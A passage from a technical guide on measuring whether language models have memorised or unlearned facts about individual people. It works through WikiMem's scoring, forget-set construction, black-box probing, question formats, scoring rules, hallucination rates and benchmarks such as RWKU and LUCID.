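The evaluator puts the person's name and each candidate value into the template and measures the negative log-likelihood of the resulting sentence. If the model associates the person with the true value, that sentence should be unusually expected. But Paris is a likely birthplace for anybody, and likelier still for somebody with a French name, so the score for a person $h$ and a value $v$ includes two corrections:

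$$s(h,v)=\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\underset{\tilde h}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is a generic subject, such as "This person". The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the real name replaces $h_0$. The names $\tilde h$ are scrambled look-alikes, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe, and the second bracket measures how much of this effect a similar name would produce. Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1.

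Suppose that a woman was born in Paris, and that Lyon and Rome are the only false values. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Paris (true) | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL with the generic subject | 12.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| NLL with her name | 8.0 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| Average NLL with look-alike names | 11.0 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| Score | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

For Paris, her name lowers the negative log-likelihood by 4.0. Look-alike names lower it by 1.0, which leaves a score of 3.0. For Rome, the look-alike names lower it more than her own name does, so the score is negative.

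With $\alpha$ at 1, the generic subject drops out because the formula adds and subtracts $\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)$ once each. The score is then the look-alike NLL minus the real name's NLL, which gives 11.0 − 8.0 for Paris, 12.6 − 12.2 for Lyon and 11.5 − 12.0 for Rome. As published, WikiMem therefore tests whether the model responds more to this name than to names that resemble it. Because both terms use the same value, the subtraction also removes most of the penalty on long values that comes from summing over tokens without dividing by their number.

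The model counts as having memorised the fact for that template if a true value scores highest. If a person has two recorded occupations, only one of them has to score highest. Staufer also treats near-synonyms such as "English" and "British English" as the same value.

The strength score measures how decisively the true value wins. Each candidate's lead is its score minus the best score among the others. Paris leads by 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the leads of Lyon and Rome are −2.6 and −3.5. The strength is the winner's lead, less the mean of all the leads, divided by their standard deviation:

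$$z^*=\frac{\Delta^*-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{2.6-(-1.17)}{2.69}\approx 1.4$$

A strength of 1.4 is almost the highest possible in a test with three candidates. Among $n$ candidates, no value can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is 1.41 for three candidates and 10 for 101. Strengths are therefore comparable only between tests with about the same number of candidates.

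### What WikiMem found

Staufer's test covered 200 people from Wikidata, half well known and half lesser known. He grouped them by page views, article length and the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers them. For each person he used five relations (occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship) in 11 phrasings, with 100 false values each time.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average memorisation rate was 38.8 per cent for the well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the others. The larger 70B version had a rate of only 18.7 per cent for the lesser-known group, so size did not guarantee a higher rate. Strength did increase with size, from 2.73 in the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, to 3.77 in Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, did surprisingly badly, scoring zero on 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer manually asked it some of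 the failed questions, with hints from Wikipedia, and it gave only general answers. He suggests that its developers may have filtered or deduplicated the training data.

Adding true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in every model, although earlier research had found that such context helps to extract personal details. Staufer guesses that the extra facts make several continuations plausible and so spread the probability among them.

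Rates for sex or gender were also low, and close to zero in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Staufer suspects that safety training is the cause. The scoring method may be at least part of the reason, because a person's sex can usually be guessed from the first name, and the look-alike correction subtracts whatever could also be guessed from a similar name.

Some of the errors come from the dataset. WikiMem marks a model wrong if it prefers "mathematician" when Wikidata has "logician", and a model can prefer a false value because it fits the template's grammar better. Storing each of the model's parameters in 4 bits made little difference to the results, but using 2 bits or fewer made the results much worse. An evaluator should therefore use the same numerical precision for the tests before and after unlearning, or the effects of compression may be mistaken for forgetting.

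### How many phrasings have to succeed

Staufer's paper is inconsistent about what its memorisation rate means. In one place it is the percentage of phrasings in which the true value ranks first. The paper then adds that a fact does not count if even one phrasing fails, and the section on limitations repeats that all 11 must succeed. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, describe the WikiMem rule in yet another way, as success in a majority of phrasings. The differences are large:

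| Rule | 4 of 11 phrasings succeed | 8 of 11 succeed | All 11 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one phrasing | Known | Known | Known |
| Share of phrasings | 36% | 73% | 100% |
| Majority | Not known | Known | Known |
| All phrasings | Not known | Not known | Known |

The published figures fit the share of successful phrasings best. An average of 22.4 per cent of five facts is about one fact per person. If a fact counted only when all 11 phrasings succeeded, we would expect many people to score zero, but only three of the 100 lesser-known people did with Llama 3.1 8B. The 38.8 per cent therefore probably means that the true value came first in about four phrasings out of ten, not that the model knew four facts in ten under every phrasing.

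When Staufer counted a fact as known if any one phrasing succeeded, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rose above 80 per cent. Chance explains little of that, because a model with no knowledge would rank the one true value first among 101 candidates about 1 per cent of the time, and would do so at least once in 11 independent attempts about 10 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't hold for sex or gender, which has far fewer than 100 distinct values.

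Which rule to use depends on the purpose of the test. The EDPB's standard for anonymity is based on the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use, and trying 11 wordings takes a few minutes, so a fact that appears under any one of them is easy to obtain. Requiring success under all 11 would count someone's birthplace as unknown even if the model revealed it under ten. Staufer also thinks the lenient rule may be enough for the legal test.

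However, a true value can rank first among 101 candidates even when the model would never write it, because the ranking uses the corrected score rather than the probability of each answer. Someone who doesn't already know a person's birthplace may also get several different answers from 11 wordings and be unable to tell which is right. A lenient pass is best treated as a reason to ask the model for the fact directly and see whether it states it.

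The share of successful phrasings is more useful than any yes-or-no rule for comparing a model before and after unlearning. A drop from nine successful phrasings to two is a large change, but the result under the lenient rule would stay the same. The strict rule is good for picking facts that the model clearly knows, so that a later failure is hard to attribute to wording.

### Letting the model supply the list

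All the methods so far need somebody to provide the facts. A person who wants to be forgotten can list details of their own life, but can't see which ones the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the list is wrong.

Researchers took 20 of the invented authors in *TOFU* and sorted 15 facts about each into three groups of five. They taught Llama 2 7B Chat the first two groups, along with facts about the other 180 authors, and withheld the third. Then they ran gradient ascent twice. In the first run, the forget set contained only one of the two groups the model had learned. In the second, it also contained the group the model had never seen. The table gives the scores after 60 steps. Recall is ROUGE-L recall, and probability is what the model assigns to the correct answer.

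| | Before | Forget set of learned facts only | Forget set with unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the forget set (recall) | 0.990 | 0.424 | 0.402 |
| Learned facts left out of it (recall) | 0.986 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Other authors (recall) | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Other authors (probability) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, removing half of what the model knew about a person weakened its knowledge of the other half no more than its knowledge of unrelated authors. In the second run, the forget set also included facts the model had never learned. This addition caused almost no extra forgetting, but the probability of correct answers about other authors fell much further than in the first run. The drop barely shows in the recall scores for those authors, so an evaluator who looked only at the generated answers would miss most of the damage.

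A rough calculation helps to explain why. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ changes the loss on another set of facts $D$ by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients, the directions in which a change of parameters raises the loss on each set fastest. The more the two directions agree, the more the step harms $D$. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for the learned facts had little in common with the gradient for other authors. The gradient for facts that the model had never learned overlapped with it far more. There was no specific memory for the training to act on, so it pushed against whatever the model uses to answer any question of that kind. A baseline is therefore useful for more than scoring: it also keeps such facts out of the forget set.

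Kim and colleagues propose building the list from the model's own answers. They give the model only a person's name and ask it five times for everything it knows about them. GPT-4o splits the answers into fact triples. If a value in a triple has facts of its own, as a book does, they ask the model for a detail such as the year of publication, and it may reply that it doesn't know. GPT-4o turns the results into questions, and the model answers each one five times. A separate program estimates how strongly these answers contradict the original one, and the researchers discard the question if the contradiction is too strong.

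For the 20 invented authors, this took about four minutes per person and gave 300 questions. About 43 per cent of the questions matched one of the 400 facts the model had learned, and together they covered about 38 per cent of those facts. Without the consistency check, the list had 757 questions, of which only 23 per cent matched, and it covered no more of the facts. These figures somewhat understate what the list captured, because an original answer often combines two facts, such as a full name and a birthplace, and counts as unmatched if the list has them separately. Even so, the list lacked most of the facts in the form the model had learned them.

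The new lists' benefit is less clear for real people. For ten of the famous people Jin and colleagues chose, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation worked almost equally well with the new lists and the benchmark's texts. The new lists made a real difference only in rejection tuning, where they lowered recall on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.368, while the benchmark's texts had no effect.

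Li and colleagues also start from a name, but represent the model's knowledge as a network. They ask the model about the person ten times and extract the names and terms in each answer. An item that appears in seven answers gets a strength of 0.7, and they discard anything below 0.2 for famous people or 0.3 for invented ones. They then ask about the person in connection with each remaining item, which brings up more items, and repeat this for two or three rounds. Finally, they follow random paths through the network, favouring the strongest links, and have the model write a question for each link on the path. For example, a link between Taylor Swift and "Blank Space" becomes a question about who released the song.

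In a comparison with *TOFU*'s profiles, the network recovered birthplaces, birth years, genres, awards and book titles. It missed gender and parents' occupations, possibly because the method looks for named things. Asking the model directly for questions and answers did find the parents' occupations, so the two approaches complement each other. The network needs more queries, roughly 880 for a famous person and 140 for an invented one. A list drawn from one model also may not suit another, because the network differs between models. For example, Llama 3 8B linked Taylor Swift closely to her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, but Llama 2 7B did not.

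Many of the "facts" in such a list are false. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in their forget sets from none to all and found that gradient ascent worked about equally well throughout. Kim and colleagues did see damage, but from facts that the model had never learned, whereas the false statements in Li and colleagues' sets were the model's own. Unlearning may therefore depend on whether the model is inclined to produce a statement, true or not. Kim and colleagues define memorised knowledge this way and deliberately include errors that the model repeats consistently. That definition makes sense for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who complained about a false murder story, but it is a poor one for an evaluator who wants to know how much a model has learned about someone.

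A list drawn from the model's answers also shouldn't be the only source of questions for testing unlearning. Any fact missing from those answers will be missing from both the forget set and the test, so unlearning will look more successful than it was.

### Deployed models that return only text

WikiMem needs the model's probability for a sentence that the evaluator has written. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots provide, at most, the probabilities of text the model produces. Asking the model to repeat the evaluator's sentence doesn't solve this, because the probabilities would then mostly reflect the instruction to repeat.

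Staufer and Morehouse adapted the method by cutting each value to its first two letters. In their example, the model receives "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" with an instruction to output only the corrected last word, and "Hogwarts" would be a sign of an association. They test the first two letters of the true value and 20 random pairs of letters, each in five phrasings, for a total of 105 queries when a fact has one true value. If the model keeps answering "Hogwarts" even when the letters are "Po" or "Wu", the association is strong. They compare the answers with those for "This person", but not with those for look-alike names. If a company reveals no probabilities, each answer counts as one vote.

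They tried this on eight models with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The method also produces a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, as it should be, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. Several models repeatedly answered that people were "ambidextrous" or that their phone number was "+1". For accounts on websites, the average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2 per cent of the answers were right.

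The researchers then had 303 ordinary EU residents test GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, on their own names. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the model was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of the 50 available features, including sex or gender (94.4 per cent), sexual orientation (82.9), native language (77.8) and eye colour (74.3). Its average accuracy across all the features that people selected was 45 per cent.

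It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of facts that GPT-4o had stored about the participants. If 80 per cent of them were heterosexual (an invented figure), a program that always gave that answer would score 80. Of the distance between that and a perfect score, GPT-4o would have covered only

$$\frac{0.829-0.80}{1-0.80}\approx 0.15$$

Names also explain a good deal of the accuracy, which was 50.3 per cent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4 per cent among the rest. A full date of birth is much better evidence that a model knows about the person, because Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at less than 1 in 35,000.

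They argue that guessing can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. The two-letter fragments weaken this argument. Every random pair contains at least one vowel, so "bl" can appear in the test only if the participant has typed in a value that begins with it, such as "blue", which gives the model a strong hint. The hint seems to matter little for famous people, since the memorisation rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent whether the researchers added no random pairs or 50, although 50 wrong pairs should make the right one much less useful as a hint. But a model has plenty of other information about famous people, and two letters of the answer could matter much more for someone it has never read about.

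Participants also chose which features to test. In an earlier survey, people had been most worried about their phone number, medical conditions and place of residence, but fewer than 3 per cent of participants tested their phone number or a medical condition. The overall average is therefore weak evidence about the details that people most want to protect.

Memorised records, inferences and guesses look the same in the output, so Staufer and colleagues also asked participants whether they had ever shared the information online, which helps distinguish them a little. The origin of a false or intrusive statement may not matter to someone who wants it gone, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for what it trained on.

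The company hosting a model may also replace it between the two rounds of testing. Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the date and the model version. It also helps to ask the same questions, on the same days, about people who have not requested any change. If the score for the target person drops from 70 to 40 and the score for the others drops from 70 to 45, most of the target's drop is due to a general change in the model.

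## Writing and scoring questions about the person

After choosing a person and measuring a baseline, the evaluator has to write questions from facts about that person and score the model's answers. Different choices at either step can produce very different results from the same model.

### One fact, many questions

The table turns one fact triple, (Stephen King, place of birth, Portland), into seven questions.

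| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | Stephen King was born in ___, Maine. | The rest of the sentence may give the answer away |
| Direct question | Where was Stephen King born? | Tests only one wording |
| Multiple choice | Was Stephen King born in Portland, Bangor, Augusta or Lewiston? | Guessing earns 25 per cent |
| Reverse question | Which novelist was born in Portland, Maine, on 21 September 1947? | With fewer details, several people may fit |
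| Alias or paraphrase | Which city does Stephen Edwin King come from? | The new wording may change the meaning |
| Another language | Où est né Stephen King ? | The model may be weaker in that language |
| Open-ended biography | Write a short biography of Stephen King. | The model may leave out facts that it knows |

A fill-in-the-blank question stays close to the text the model trained on, so the model may only need to continue a familiar sentence. A multiple-choice question lets the model recognise an answer it could not produce, but the wrong options have to be plausible. If a question asked where Stephen King was born and the wrong options were Kyoto, Lima and Cairo, a model could pick Portland just by knowing that he is American. Reverse questions need their own baseline, because a model can answer correctly in one direction and fail in the other.

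Questions in other languages also need a separate baseline. In *FactNet* (2026), 22.4 per cent of GPT-4o's attempted answers were wrong in one group of languages and 44.1 per cent in another.

The evaluator scores a biography by splitting it into separate statements and checking each one. Suppose a biography contains 12 statements, 9 of them correct, and covers 8 of the 40 facts on the evaluator's list. Its precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and its recall is 8/40, or 0.2. The low recall means little by itself, since any short biography of King leaves out most of his life. Biographies are more useful for finding false statements that nobody would have thought to ask about.

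### How RWKU's questions were made

For RWKU, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages from each person's Wikipedia page and had it draft more questions than they needed. They told it to write questions with a single short correct answer and to avoid open-ended questions and requests for lists. After filtering and manual checks, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions (about 16 per person), 2,879 direct questions (about 14) and 6,984 harder questions (about 35) remained.

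The harder questions come in nine types, meant to draw out facts that a model no longer gives when asked plainly. Some add a request before the question or an encouraging phrase after it. Others assign a role, offer a choice of answers, reverse the question, use synonyms or aliases, give background, include another question with its answer, or switch languages.

The table shows average scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. Lower scores after unlearning mean more forgetting. The three training methods updated all the parameters.

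| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct | Harder | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 33.1 |

Refusal training looks successful on direct questions but nearly useless on fill-in-the-blank ones, probably because the model learned to refuse things that look like questions. The overall score of 33.1 doesn't show this difference because it is close to the average over all the questions, more than half of which are of the harder types. An evaluator should therefore report each format separately.

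The published examples also show that a manual check can miss repetition and errors. Of 20 sample questions about King, four ask for his pseudonym, Richard Bachman, three have the answer *Carrie*, and the full set covers only about 14 different facts. One "reverse" question asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, an early influence on King. A model that had forgotten King completely could still answer "William Golding", and the benchmark would count this as a failure to forget. Another question asks what alias the author of *Lord of the Flies* published under and gives William Golding, his real name, as the answer.

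### Scoring rules and how they fail

Exact match gives credit only if the answer is the same as the reference answer. Evaluators usually put both texts in lower case and remove punctuation and articles such as "the" before comparing them, as in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). Answer containment is more lenient and requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the answer.

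ROUGE-L recall, which Jin and colleagues use for all their questions about the target, gives partial credit:

$$R_L=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,a)}{|r|}$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of words in the reference $r$, and $\mathrm{LCS}(r,a)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both $r$ and the answer $a$, possibly with other words in between.

If the reference is "Portland, Maine", the answer "Portland, Oregon" scores 0.5 because it matches one of the two words, even though it names a different city. The table applies the three rules to this answer and others.

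| Answer | Verdict | Exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Maine | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| He was born in Portland, Maine. | Correct | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Maine, in the city of Portland | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Portland, Oregon | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bangor, not Portland, Maine | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| I do not know the answer. | Declined | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

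ROUGE-L recall gives the wrong answer "Portland, Oregon" the same score as a correct answer with the words in a different order. A reference that is too short or too long can make the scores even less accurate. One of RWKU's blanks reads "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine", and its reference is just "Portland", so "Portland, Oregon" scores 1.0. Another blank has the reference "On Writing: A Memoir of the Craft". A model that answers "On Writing", as most readers would, matches two of the seven words and scores 0.29.

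Multiple-choice tests usually report accuracy, the share of questions for which the model picks the right option. Accuracy should fall to the level of chance after successful forgetting, and not to zero. If $a$ is the accuracy and $k$ the number of options, the score corrected for guessing is

$$\frac{a-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

With four options, an accuracy of 40 per cent becomes 20 per cent after correcting for guessing. An accuracy well below chance is suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answer, or something that goes with it, to avoid it so consistently.

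A judge model is a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. It can accept "Maine, in the city of Portland" and reject "Bangor, not Portland, Maine", so it is usually the best choice for free-form answers. Judge models and other automatic scorers still make mistakes, particularly with unusual refusals. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a human check of 48 answers found two refusals that the automatic classifier had missed, with wording such as "the provided excerpt does not contain".

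People should therefore check a sample of the scores, but it matters how they choose it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a check on 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. A judge model had disputed 11 of them, and the other 89 came from a random sample. Disputed claims made up 11 per cent of the sample but only 11 in 300 of the population, so the researchers weighted the two groups accordingly:

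$$\hat p=\frac{289}{300}\,\hat p_{\text{random}}+\frac{11}{300}\,\hat p_{\text{disputed}}$$

Here each $\hat p$ is the share of claims in which the verifier missed an error. Simply pooling the 100 claims would have overstated that share about threefold.

### Counting correct, wrong and declined answers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before unlearning and 20 after. After unlearning, it might decline the other 80 or answer them all falsely. Its accuracy is 20% either way, but someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, would care a great deal about the difference.

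Unaltered models vary in the same way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8 per cent of subjects. Llama gave false answers for 30.0 per cent and Gemma for 58.7 per cent, because Llama declined to answer much more often.

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI has published few details of how it works, as Willison (2025) noted when he quoted the April 2025 results for o1, o3 and o4-mini. The newer figures in the table come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025). OpenAI reports only correct and wrong answers, so the "declined" column is the remainder. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

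| Model and date of results | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3, April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 30% | 49% | 21% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 16% | 53% | 31% | 23% |

Compared with o1, o3 gave more correct answers and about twice as many wrong ones. Accuracy alone would make o3 look simply better at recalling facts about people. The two results for o4-mini have the same accuracy, but their wrong-answer rates differ by 12 points. OpenAI may have changed the model's settings or the scoring between the two tests.

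OpenAI's recent reports on hallucination use other tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, a deliberately difficult selection that is not specifically about people. The newest figures from a comparable question set are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers subjects such as law, health and business. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

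That 4 per cent is not comparable with the "wrong" column above, because Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, while OpenAI divides it by the number of all questions. By Artificial Analysis's definition, o3's rate on PersonQA would be 33/41, or 80 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by publishing all three counts.

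### How many questions are enough

A model that fails every question about a person may still know plenty that nobody asked about. If the questions are a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked, and the model fails all $n$ of them, then with 95 per cent confidence the share that it could still answer is at most

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

RWKU has an average of 14 direct questions per person. If a model fails all 14, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of such questions it can answer is still 19 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 questions, all failed, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. The questions should cover different facts, because asking for King's pseudonym in four ways tests that fact better but gives almost no evidence of what the model knows about his childhood.

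The formula also assumes that a model fails a question only if it lacks the fact, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models giving wrong answers with high certainty despite knowing the right ones.

Random sampling also requires a complete list of facts, which nobody has for a real person. The nearest substitute is to extract every fact from a fixed collection of texts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with LUCID, a program that writes questions automatically, and tests it on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark in which a model has to forget a collection of news articles or books.

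LUCID first uses a program to extract fact triples from both the forget set and the retain set. It then deletes any triple from the forget set that also appears in the retain set, since the model is supposed to keep that fact. Finally, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives each remaining triple with the passage it came from and writes questions about it.

The second stage removed about a third of the triples, leaving 16,912 for the news articles and 27,254 for the books. For the news articles, it also reduced the number of apparently remembered answers after unlearning by 71 to 73 per cent when LUCID compared wording, and by 58 to 59 per cent when it compared meaning. Without this stage, an evaluator would count many answers as failures of the unlearning method even though the model could be expected to retain them.

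MUSE has 100 questions for each collection. Jiang and colleagues counted a triple as covered if both of its endpoints, such as a person and a place, appeared in a question. By this measure, the questions covered 0.78 per cent of the original triples for the news articles and 7.11 per cent for the books. Both figures overstate the coverage. The figure for the books amounts to 2,922 triples, or 29 per question, which is more facts than a short question can test.

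LUCID produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books. The table shows how many answers about the news articles counted as remembered. "Wording" means a ROUGE-L recall of 1, and "meaning" means that a separate program classified the answer as equivalent to the reference. Both unlearning methods penalized changes to the model's predictions on the retain set.

| | MUSE: wording | MUSE: meaning | LUCID: wording | LUCID: meaning |
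|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 19 | 4,688 (6.7%) | 23,605 (33.9%) |
| Gradient ascent | 18 | 3 | 3,702 (5.3%) | 21,650 (31.1%) |
| Negative preference optimisation | 19 | 6 | 3,780 (5.4%) | 21,571 (31.0%) |

Jiang and colleagues say that testing with LUCID found about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge as testing with MUSE. Before unlearning, the counts were 23,605 and 19 when answers were scored by meaning, a ratio of 1,242 to 1. But LUCID had 696 times as many questions, so the rate of remembered answers was only 1.8 times as high. When answers were scored by wording, LUCID's rate was about a fifth of MUSE's. The counts are also of questions, not facts, and LUCID has about four questions per fact.

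When answers were scored by meaning, gradient ascent removed 84 per cent of the remembered answers in MUSE's test but only 8 per cent in LUCID's. A model developer relying on MUSE's 100 questions would have thought the method far more effective than LUCID's larger test suggests.

That 8 per cent may be too pessimistic. The comparison has no reference model, so nobody can tell how many of the 21,650 remaining answers a model could give without having seen the articles. Some could be lucky guesses or facts from pretraining. When Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand, 76 per cent of the triples from the news articles were accurate, but only 61 per cent of those from the books. The questions were better, with correct answers for 91 per cent of those from the articles and 84 per cent of those from the books. LUCID also removes shared facts only when the triples match exactly, so it would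 miss a fact that appeared as "born in" in one set and "place of birth" in the other.

The program that judges meaning may be unreliable too. After one version of negative preference optimisation on the books, the number of remembered answers in MUSE's test fell from 25 to 0 when scored by wording but rose from 15 to 34 when scored by meaning. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model new facts about the books, so at least one scoring rule probably misjudged the altered model's output. By the formula above, the 0 is compatible with up to 3 per cent of answers surviving, and LUCID found 1.3 per cent with the same wording rule.

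An evaluator could adapt LUCID to a person by keeping only triples with that person as subject or value. The resulting questions would cover the chosen texts well but would miss anything the model had learned about the person elsewhere.

### A checklist for a defensible question set

- List the facts before writing any questions, and publish how many facts the questions cover. Ask about each fact in several formats and report the formats separately.
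- Put the questions to a model that cannot know the person, or replace the name with an invented one. Drop or rewrite any question that such a model often answers correctly.
- For each question about the target person, check that a model which had forgotten them should fail it. The question about *Lord of the Flies* would not pass this check.
- Write down all acceptable answers in advance, such as both the short and the full title of a book. Then keep the questions, instructions and scoring rule the same for both rounds. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.
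- Keep two groups of questions out of the unlearning data. New wordings of facts in the forget set show whether the training affected more than particular sentences. Questions about facts that the forget set omits show whether it affected the rest of what the model knows about the person. Whoever tunes the unlearning method should not see either group.
- Keep some questions unpublished, and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there was little sign that models had learned the public answers.
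- Count correct, wrong and declined answers separately. If a reverse question doesn't mention King and the model replies that it can't discuss Stephen King, count that as a correct answer, because the refusal gives away his name.
- Have people check a sample of the scores from each round. A damaged model may produce garbled text that the scorer never had to deal with before unlearning.
- Give confidence intervals, which Jin and colleagues do not. If a model still knows 12 of 60 independently sampled facts, the estimate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 32. When there are several questions per fact, calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole facts, each with all its questions. For a claim about people in general, resample whole people.

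## Questions about relatives, colleagues and other associates

Questions about the target person's associates can test whether unlearning removed too much or too little. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should still be able to name the director of the film of *The Shining*. If it can't, the unlearning removed more than intended. Other questions test for incomplete forgetting. If a developer erases the fact that X's sister is Y, but the model can still report that X and Y have the same mother and that Y is a woman, anyone who asks for those facts can deduce the erased one.

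The two purposes can conflict over a single question. A correct answer to "Who is Y's mother?" shows that the model has kept a fact about Y, as it should, but that fact is also an unwanted clue to the erased one. The evaluator therefore has to decide, before seeing any answers, which questions the model should pass and which it should fail.

### Facts that the model should keep

To find associates for the 200 famous people in RWKU, Jin and colleagues started with the links on each person's Wikipedia page. They filtered the linked subjects by popularity and used GPT-4 to look for those closely related to the target person but not entirely part of what the model should forget. GPT-4 then wrote questions from each associate's own Wikipedia page and was told not to involve the target person. There are 11,379 questions, or about 57 per target person. Of the total, 5,846 are fill-in-the-blank and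 5,533 are direct.

A model that has unlearned Stephen King should still answer correctly when asked who plays Jack Torrance (Jack Nicholson), who directed *The Shawshank Redemption* (Frank Darabont), and when *The Green Mile* is set (during the Great Depression).

The published examples for King all concern films, and the full set probably covers few private relatives because of the popularity filter. A model's training data probably includes thousands of documents that mention Jack Nicholson but not King, whereas most of the text about a celebrity's little-known brother may come from pages about the celebrity. The benchmark may therefore miss the associates most exposed to damage.

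Some of the fill-in-the-blank questions are also too easy to reveal damage. In one, the missing word is in "Rita Hayworth and ___ Redemption", and the sentence begins with the title *The Shawshank Redemption*. In another, the missing word is the first name of a film director called Kubrick. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 95.6 out of 100 on the fill-in-the-blank questions about associates and 85.3 on the direct ones.

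Liu and colleagues set a stricter test in WPU, where some of the facts to keep appear on the target person's own page. For example, Wilhelm Wattenbach's page includes both his birthplace, Rantzau, and the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein, in northern Germany. A developer may well use that page as the training text for unlearning. The model should lose Wattenbach's birthplace and keep Rantzau's location, but gradient ascent doesn't distinguish between the two facts.

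Their own method tries to separate the two by changing only the target's name. They replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with the names of several other people, record the original model's predictions about each of them, and train the model to match the average of those predictions for Wattenbach. Because they leave the word "Rantzau" unchanged, the model should keep its knowledge of the place.

After Sun and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, they asked where Rantzau was, and the model placed it in New York State. They trace the mistake to a training passage that replaced Germany with the United States. A score that counts correct answers would show that the model had lost a fact, but not that it had also learned a false one.

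### Where a person's facts end

Suppose a person's facts are those with that person as subject or value. Tabitha King's marriage then belongs to both her and Stephen King, because (Tabitha King, spouse, Stephen King) and the reverse triple describe the same marriage, while her career as a novelist belongs only to her. If he asked to be forgotten, the model should no longer be able to name her husband, even though she made no such request. An evaluator could preserve all her facts instead, but then a single question about her would reveal his marriage.

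The rule also gives odd results for facts that are one step away from him.

| Fact | Is Stephen King its subject or value? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tabitha King's husband is Stephen King | Yes | It is equally a fact about her |
| Tabitha King is the mother of the novelist Joe Hill | No | Together with the marriage, it suggests who Hill's father is |
| Nellie Ruth King's maiden name was Pillsbury | No | She was King's mother, and RWKU treats this as a fact to forget |
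| The film *The Shawshank Redemption* comes from a 1982 novella | No | King wrote the novella, but RWKU treats this as a fact to keep |
| The film *The Shining* takes place at the Overlook Hotel | No | The hotel comes from King's novel, but RWKU treats this as a fact to keep |

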